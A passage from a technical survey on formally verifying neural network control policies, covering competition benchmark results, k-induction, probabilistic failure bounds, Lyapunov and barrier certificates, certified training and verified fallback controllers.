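| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car-like vehicle reaches its goal within 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Same task, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
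| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Docking spacecraft obeys its speed limit for 40 s | Undecided | – | Undecided |

For 10 of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample. Many of the proofs depended on splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes. It divided the robot's into 640 boxes for the ordinary policy but only 25 for the robustly trained one. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction.

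The docking benchmark remained unsolved, although its dynamics and network are fairly simple. CORA's enclosures grew out of control even though its simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which is non-linear in the spacecraft's position and velocity. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run involves 500 decisions, each of which can make the enclosure looser. CORA was the only tool to prove the cart-pole property, and it did so only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each coordinate.

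The results also depend on assumptions about the environment. In one benchmark, a collision avoidance system advises a pilot, who can follow the advice with different accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved that it stays clear of the other aircraft for ten steps if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. When the pilot makes the worst choice, CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation. In another benchmark, three tools proved that a pendulum controller satisfies the required property when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the control as changing continuously, and it found a run that violates the property under that assumption.

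None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than in the largest networks that verifiers can check for single decisions. Progress has also been slow recently. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

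### Several copies of the network in one query

A policy verifier can also check several steps in a single query by unrolling the policy into one copy of the network per step, as for policies with memory. Here, the constraints link each copy to the next through the environment. The verifier then searches for a run of k steps that starts in an allowed state and ends in a bad one. This search can find violations, but a proof covers only the first k steps.

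*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended this to runs of any length with k-induction. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, uses Marabou as the verifier. To prove that something good eventually happens, the tool checks whether the system could go k steps in a row without it, starting from any state. If not, no run can go on forever without it. If the verifier finds such a sequence, it may start in a state that the system never reaches, so the tool increases k and tries again. Between these attempts, the tool also searches for real violations from the initial states.

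For the braking policy, suppose that both coordinates run from −2 to 2, and that x2 rises by at least 0.3 whenever the policy continues, while x1 can change in any way. The policy continues only if x2 is below −1.2. It can therefore continue three times in a row, at −2, −1.7 and −1.4, but by the fourth step x2 is at least −1.1 and the policy must brake. Queries with k = 1, 2 and 3 each return a sequence of states, but the query with k = 4 has no solution, which proves that the policy never continues forever.

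Amir and colleagues applied the method to Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its neural network has 48 hidden neurons and takes three measurements of network conditions from each of the last ten steps. With k = 2, the tool proved within seconds that Aurora eventually speeds up when conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually slows down when conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

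The queries allowed any measurements in the stated range, as long as two consecutive inputs agreed on the nine measurements of each kind that they share, so the proofs needed no detailed model of the internet. Such loose constraints make a proof widely applicable, but they can also allow sequences that would never occur in practice. Verifying a robot's policy would require more detailed constraints to describe how the robot moves. In either case, the copies of the network multiply the number of neurons, and the running time can grow exponentially with k.

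When a property is false, whiRL 2.0 can measure by how much. Aurora should never slow down in excellent conditions, but earlier work had found cases where it does. Amir and colleagues used a binary search, with one verifier query per step, to find a limit on how much it slows down at the next step. They also used such searches to compare several versions of Aurora that had earned similar rewards in training. Under poor conditions, some versions failed to slow down only if the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements was large enough, while for others the absolute values mattered. Policies with similar rewards can therefore behave differently in conditions absent from training.

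### Bounding the probability of failure

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Requiring that such a policy never fail may be too strict, so the aim is instead to find how likely it is to fail. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) build a simplified model with finitely many states, each of which stands for a whole region of real states. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of failure in this model.

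Mixed-integer programming supplies bounds on the probability of each action over each region. Suppose the braking policy turned its two scores into probabilities with softmax. If m is the margin of "brake", the probability of "continue" is

1/(1 + eᵐ).

Over the square from −1 to 1, the margin lies between 0.2 and 2.2, so this probability lies between 0.10 and 0.45.

Next, a model of the environment gives a region that contains every state that each action can lead to. Repeating this for k steps produces an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker works backwards from the last step and always assumes the worst probabilities in each range. If the failure probability is at most 0.2 after continuing and at most 0.01 after braking, the bound for the square is

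0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.01 ≈ 0.096.

Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never lower than the true failure probability for any state in the region. It may be much higher if the ranges are wide, because the calculation can combine probabilities that never occur at the same state. Splitting the regions can reduce this gap. In the upper half of the square, where x2 is positive, the margin is at least 1.2 and the probability of continuing is at most 0.23, which lowers the bound to about 0.054. Their method uses samples to decide where a split would reduce the uncertainty most.

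The environment model must be known, and in the version they present, each action has exactly one outcome in each state. They say random effects are easy to add, and their earlier work covered actions that sometimes fail. The method can require a lot of computation because the number of regions can grow quickly. With three actions and four pieces per region, a region can have 12 successors, so seven steps could produce about 36 million regions unless many coincide.

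Model checkers can also calculate how much an attacker could change such a probability. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this for small environments whose states consist of whole numbers. At each state, a program runs the policy on every allowed distortion of one chosen input and lists the resulting actions. The model checker then finds the highest and lowest probabilities an attacker could produce by picking actions from these lists. In an example with five states, distortions of 1 raise the probability of reaching one particular state from 0 to 1.

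This method needs no neural network verifier, because it can try every distortion. With continuous observations, margin queries could supply the list of actions instead. The method needs a complete model of the environment, including all transition probabilities, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

The properties can be more specific than a low reward. Gross and colleagues, for example, mention the probability that a self-driving taxi picks up a passenger who never arrives. Marzari and colleagues describe a common approach for requirements about the order of events. It translates the requirement into an automaton that tracks which events have happened, and combines the automaton with the model of the environment. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

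### Guaranteeing the total reward

A list of possible actions at each state can also give a lower bound on the total reward. Starting from the initial state, the policy verifier follows every listed action in a simulator, does the same at each new state, and takes the lowest total as the bound. If every decision is certified, there is only one run to follow, which is why the fully certified Pong policies had a guaranteed reward. Each decision with two possible actions may double the number of runs, so ten such decisions give up to 1,024 runs and 200 give up to about 10⁶⁰. The method also needs a deterministic simulator that can restart from any state.

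*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines such a search with certificates from randomised smoothing instead of a neural network verifier. It averages the policy's action values over random noise in the observation, which limits how quickly the values can change as the observation changes. If the best action's averaged value is far enough above the others, no small perturbation can change which action is chosen. The certificates cover this smoothed policy, not the original network.

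CROP's second method adds noise throughout the run and bounds the total reward directly. This avoids the branching, but the bound weakens as the run gets longer. If the perturbation at each step has a Euclidean length of up to ε, the perturbations over T steps have a combined length of up to ε√T. Over 400 steps, the combined perturbation can therefore be 20 times as large as the perturbation allowed at a single step. The search gives tighter bounds when there are few enough branches to explore. CROP uses both methods to compare existing training methods on two Atari games, a highway driving task and cartpole.

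## Guarantees that hold for all time

Step-by-step enclosures cover a fixed number of steps and usually become looser as the run gets longer. To reason about runs of any length, engineers can use a method from control theory. They look for a function that assigns a number to each state, then prove how that number changes in a single step. If the proof covers every state in a region, and the system never leaves that region, what they proved about the change holds at every step of every run.

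A Lyapunov function falls at every step, which shows that the system settles at a resting point. A barrier function is positive or zero in a region of safe states and never becomes negative during a run, which shows that the system stays in that region. Both are called certificates, and both can be neural networks trained together with the policy.

### A number that falls at every step

Let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state when the policy π controls a system with dynamics f, and let x* be the resting point, so that g(x*) = x*. Li and colleagues give three conditions for a Lyapunov function V on a region that the system never leaves:

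V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) at every state, for some κ > 0

The last condition means that V loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches x*.

In a system whose next state is x + u, the earlier policy u = −0.5x halves the state at every step. With V = x², the value after one step is 0.25x², so V changes by −0.75x² and the conditions hold with κ = 0.75. It follows, without simulation, that a run starting at x = 1 has V below 0.001 after five steps.

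A policy that fails the check with one V may still be stable, because a different V might pass. Suppose that a policy makes the state (x1, x2) move to (0.5x1 + 2x2, 0.5x2). This system settles at (0, 0), but from (0, 1) it first moves further away, to (2, 0.5). The squared distance x1² + x2² rises from 1 to 4.25 in that step, so it is not a Lyapunov function. V = x1² + 10x2², which gives x2 more weight, is one. It falls from 10 to 6.5 in the same step, and by at least 10% in a step from any other state except (0, 0).

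### Policy, dynamics and V in one graph

The verifier has to show that

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)

is never positive in the region. Li and colleagues build F as a single computation graph. The state x enters the policy, the policy's control and x enter the dynamics, and the resulting next state enters V. A second copy of V receives x directly, and the graph combines the two values. The result is a function with a state as input and one number as output, which a verifier can bound as it bounds a margin. Designers often choose a form for V that is zero at x* and positive elsewhere by construction, so F is all that remains to check.

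Bounding the parts separately would lose too much precision, as it did with the policy and the dynamics. For x between 0.4 and 1 in the one-dimensional example, V(x) is at least 0.16 and V(0.5x) is at most 0.25. These bounds allow V to rise by as much as 0.09, although it falls by at least 0.12 everywhere in that range.

When time is continuous, the condition concerns the rate at which V changes, which depends on the gradient of V. The auto_LiRPA library extends the graph with nodes that compute this gradient and bounds them like any other nodes.

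### The area around the resting point

At x = 0, V is zero and cannot fall further. Close to 0, it falls by only 0.75x², which is soon smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds.

Splitting the region does not remove this problem. Suppose that a verifier bounds x² from below by a tangent and 0.25x² from above by a chord. On the box from 0 to 0.1, with the tangent at the midpoint, the decrease in V is at least

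(0.1x − 0.0025) − 0.025x = 0.075x − 0.0025,

which is −0.0025 at x = 0. On the box from 0 to 0.05 the lower bound is −0.000625. Each halving divides the error by four, but the box that touches zero never passes. A better tangent makes the error smaller without removing it.

One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. In an example from Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and F only has to stay below 10⁻⁶. V then falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵ and may stop there. For V = x², the proof guarantees only that the state gets within about 0.003 of the resting point.

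The other remedy is to leave out a small zone and check only the states where V lies between two values c1 and c2. In continuous time, this proves that every run starting in the larger zone enters the smaller one and stays there, provided that runs cannot leave through the sides of the box being checked. In discrete time, a run inside the smaller zone could jump over the checked states in one step, so the verifier must also rule that out.

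### From level sets to boxes

The conditions on V apply to a region the system never leaves, and a box is often not one. In the two-coordinate example, the box where x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1 contains (0, 1), but the next state, (2, 0.5), lies outside it. V falls in that step, but nobody has checked the conditions outside the box.

A level set of V solves this. It contains every state with V(x) < ρ, for some threshold ρ. If V falls at every state in the set, the next state also has V below ρ, so it is still in the set. With V = x1² + 10x2² and ρ = 1, the level set is an ellipse that fits inside the box and takes up about a quarter of it. Every run that starts in the ellipse stays there and settles at (0, 0).

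Verifiers, however, take boxes as input rather than ellipses. The simplest workaround is to prove that V falls throughout a box and then find the largest level set inside it. Li and colleagues warn that this often fails even when V is a valid certificate. For example, if the next state is x³, V = x² falls when |x| is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The check therefore fails on the box from −1.5 to 1.5, although every run that starts between −0.9 and 0.9 settles at 0.

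They therefore move the level set into the property. For every x in a box B, the verifier checks:

if V(x) < ρ, then F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) is in B.

An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the verifier has to prove that either V(x) ≥ ρ or both conclusions hold. During branch and bound, it can discard a smaller box as soon as the bounds show that V is at least ρ throughout the box. In the two-coordinate example with ρ = 1, it can discard every box where x2 is above 0.5, because V is at least 2.5 there. Boxes that cross the edge of the level set may need more splitting.

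The check also covers all later steps, because a state in B with V below ρ leads to another such state, to which the same proof applies. All such states form a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system settles.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, express the whole condition as one number that must not be positive:

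min( ρ − V(x), ReLU(F(x)) + the total distance by which g(x) leaves B ).

With ρ = 20 and κ = 0.1 in the two-coordinate example, the state (0, 1) gives ρ − V = 10. F is negative, but the next state lies 1 unit outside the box, so the result is min(10, 1) = 1 and the state is a counterexample. With ρ = 1, the state lies outside the level set, so the result is −9 and the state passes.

### Keeping out of unsafe states

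Some systems only need to stay safe and never settle. If the state flips from x to −x at every step, no Lyapunov function exists, but a run that starts between −1 and 1 clearly stays there. A barrier function h can prove this kind of property. In discrete time it needs two conditions:

- Every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is safe.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

For the flipping state, h = 1 − |x| meets the second condition, and it meets the first if every state between −1 and 1 is safe.

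A barrier often has to account for more than whether the system is safe now. A car 10 metres from a wall has not hit it, but at 20 metres per second it soon will. If the car can slow down by 5 metres per second each second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The function h = d − v²/10 subtracts this stopping distance from the distance d to the wall. It stays constant while the car brakes fully, so a policy that starts braking fully before h reaches zero never hits the wall. At 20 metres per second, the car has to start braking at least 40 metres away.

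A barrier can also turn a certificate for single decisions into one for whole runs. The braking policy brakes everywhere in the square where x1 and x2 run from −1 to 1, and the barrier is h = 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|). If braking halves both coordinates, a run that starts in the square stays there, so the policy brakes forever. If braking made a coordinate 10% larger, the state could leave the square and the argument would fail.

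In continuous time, Li and colleagues require h to change at a rate of at least −αh for some α > 0. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. A control barrier function only requires that some allowed control satisfies this inequality at each state. In many systems the rate is linear in the control, so the verifier only has to consider the corners of the set of allowed controls. Marzari and colleagues describe how a program can then use the certificate while the system runs to change or reject any action that would violate it.

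### Training with counterexamples

For complicated systems, nobody can write down V by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a common solution called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a learner and a verifier take turns. The 2025 paper trains the certificate on sampled states and uses the full model of the system to check it:

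1. The learner trains V, and often the policy as well, to reduce violations of the conditions at the sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again.
4. If it proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

The training may be as crude as the designer likes, because the guarantee rests entirely on the final proof.

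Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe three difficulties in applying this loop to larger systems. First, counterexamples become extremely sparse as the number of state coordinates grows, yet a single one invalidates the certificate. Second, training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified region, which sometimes disappears. An empty region has no violations, so training must also be designed to keep the region large. Third, verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Checking a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take over two hours.

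The method trains a safety certificate that estimates the worst constraint violation in the rest of a run. It first removes counterexamples in large batches with a gradient-based search, and starts the slower verifier only when that search finds almost none. To keep the certified region from shrinking, it adds safe states from which the system enters the region in one step. Training also encourages neighbouring states to activate the same neurons, so the verifier has fewer linear pieces to check. The final proof uses mixed-integer programming because the networks were small.

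In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and others used counterexamples to train policies and Lyapunov functions that α,β-CROWN could verify by splitting the state space. Their largest example was a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. Verification took 1.1 hours when the policy received the full state and 8.9 hours when it used a state estimated from sensor outputs, because the verifier then also had to cover the estimation errors.

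### Training with the bounds

A network with no counterexamples can still be hard to verify. Its true violation is zero everywhere, but the verifier's bounds on that violation may be loose, and the verifier then needs many splits. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds themselves, with a method called CT-BaB.

Certified training for image classifiers uses a small box around each image. But a Lyapunov condition has to hold over the whole region, and bounds over a single box that large are useless. CT-BaB therefore divides the region into smaller boxes and trains on those. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the violation of the condition and adjusts the policy and V to lower that bound. After each pass through the boxes, it halves those where it still cannot prove the condition, each along the coordinate that gives the lowest training loss. Difficult parts of the region therefore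 end up with more and smaller boxes.

The training also includes a gradient-based search for actual counterexamples, which removes most violations early, and a term that rewards a large certified region. Some boxes may remain unproved when training ends. α,β-CROWN then makes the final check, using the boxes from training to reduce the work.

The table compares CT-BaB with the 2024 results for the quadrotor.

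| What the policy observes | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, CT-BaB | Certified region with CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times as large |
| Sensor outputs | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times as large |

The improvement in the region is smaller than the increase in volume suggests. The quadrotor's state has six coordinates, so a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The speed-up also depends on which models are compared. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor model from certified training was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

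### Certificates in the competition

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition test certificates of this kind. One of them, cersyve, comes from the team that developed the safety certificates trained in three stages. It covers control tasks with two to six state coordinates, and each network includes the dynamics, the constraints and the policy. The verifier must check, over the whole bounded state space, that the certified region contains only safe states and that the system never leaves that region.

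Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 cersyve queries, proving six and refuting six, under time limits that totaled less than 20 minutes. SuperSimple, which never splits a query, found all six counterexamples but proved nothing, so single-pass bounds were too loose for any of the six proofs.

The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests the Lyapunov stability of a policy trained with CT-BaB. It has six state coordinates and 275 parameters. Each of its 80 queries covers a random ring of states where V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any of the properties, although NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

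Clip-and-Verify, which removes inputs that are already proved from each box, suits Lyapunov queries because they have few inputs and need many splits. The α,β-CROWN team says in Kaulen and colleagues' report that Clip-and-Verify reduced both the problem size and the total running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions. Running time fell by less on the controller stability benchmark described earlier.

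### A verified fallback for an unverified policy

A system can combine a large policy that may be impossible to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that has been proved safe. In the Simplex architecture, the unverified policy acts until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, then a certified backup controller takes over.

Suppose a fallback policy halves the state x, and the states from −1 to 1 are safe. At x = 0.8, the unverified policy proposes an action that would move the state to 1.2. The monitor rejects it, and the fallback moves the state to 0.4 instead. As long as the monitor accepts only actions that keep the state between −1 and 1, the fallback can always take over. This keeps the system safe, but under the unverified policy the state could wander within that range forever without settling.

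*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses goal-reaching tasks. Its CALF-Wrapper combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback policy that is known to reach a set of goal states and stay there. At each step, the wrapper chooses between the two using the trained policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward. The choice takes one evaluation of the critic, one random number and a few comparisons. The wrapper needs no model of the system and no further training.

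They prove that, under their assumptions about the fallback, the combination also reaches the goal and stays there. They bound the probability that it takes too long or strays too far on the way. In four simulated tasks, the wrapper could perform well while reaching the goal in every observed run.

The proof assumes that the fallback succeeds. Classical control theory can provide that guarantee, as can a verified Lyapunov function if the fallback is a neural network. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints. A robot could hit something on the way to its goal, so a task with obstacles also needs a barrier function or a monitor.

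### When the model is wrong

A verified certificate applies to g, which contains the dynamics. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, and Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates shift the work of verification and add modelling assumptions. If the real system differs from the model, V may rise where it was proved to fall.

In the one-dimensional example, the proof is correct, but it applies only to the model, whose next state is x + u. Suppose the real system's next state is 1.6x + u. With u = −0.5x, the state becomes 1.1x, so V = x² grows by 21% at every step and the system moves away from the resting point.

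A verifier can account for uncertainty specified in advance. If the next state is ax + u, with a between 0.9 and 1.2, a becomes an extra input to the query. The next state lies between 0.4x and 0.7x, so V falls by at least 51% for every a in this range. A wider range makes the proof harder, and at a = 1.5 the state stays the same, so V does not fall.

Disturbances such as wind can also enter as an extra input w. Li and colleagues then require

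V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much a disturbance can add to V. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ is at most ρ, a run that starts with V at most ρ stays there, provided that the next state never leaves the box. For a next state of 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the condition holds with V = x², κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². This gives ν = 0.02 and ν/κ = 0.04, so a state that starts between −0.2 and 0.2 never leaves that range. The system may not settle at 0, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds it at 0.2.

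The same approach can cover the error of a learned model if someone can bound that error. In LSNC-ReLU, a small neural network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion so that the query contains only ReLUs. The 68 proofs apply to this network. To transfer them to the original equations, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the network and the equations over the whole region, then verify the policy again with that difference as a disturbance. Transferring them to a physical drone would also require a bound on the difference between the equations and the drone's actual motion, which test flights can only estimate.
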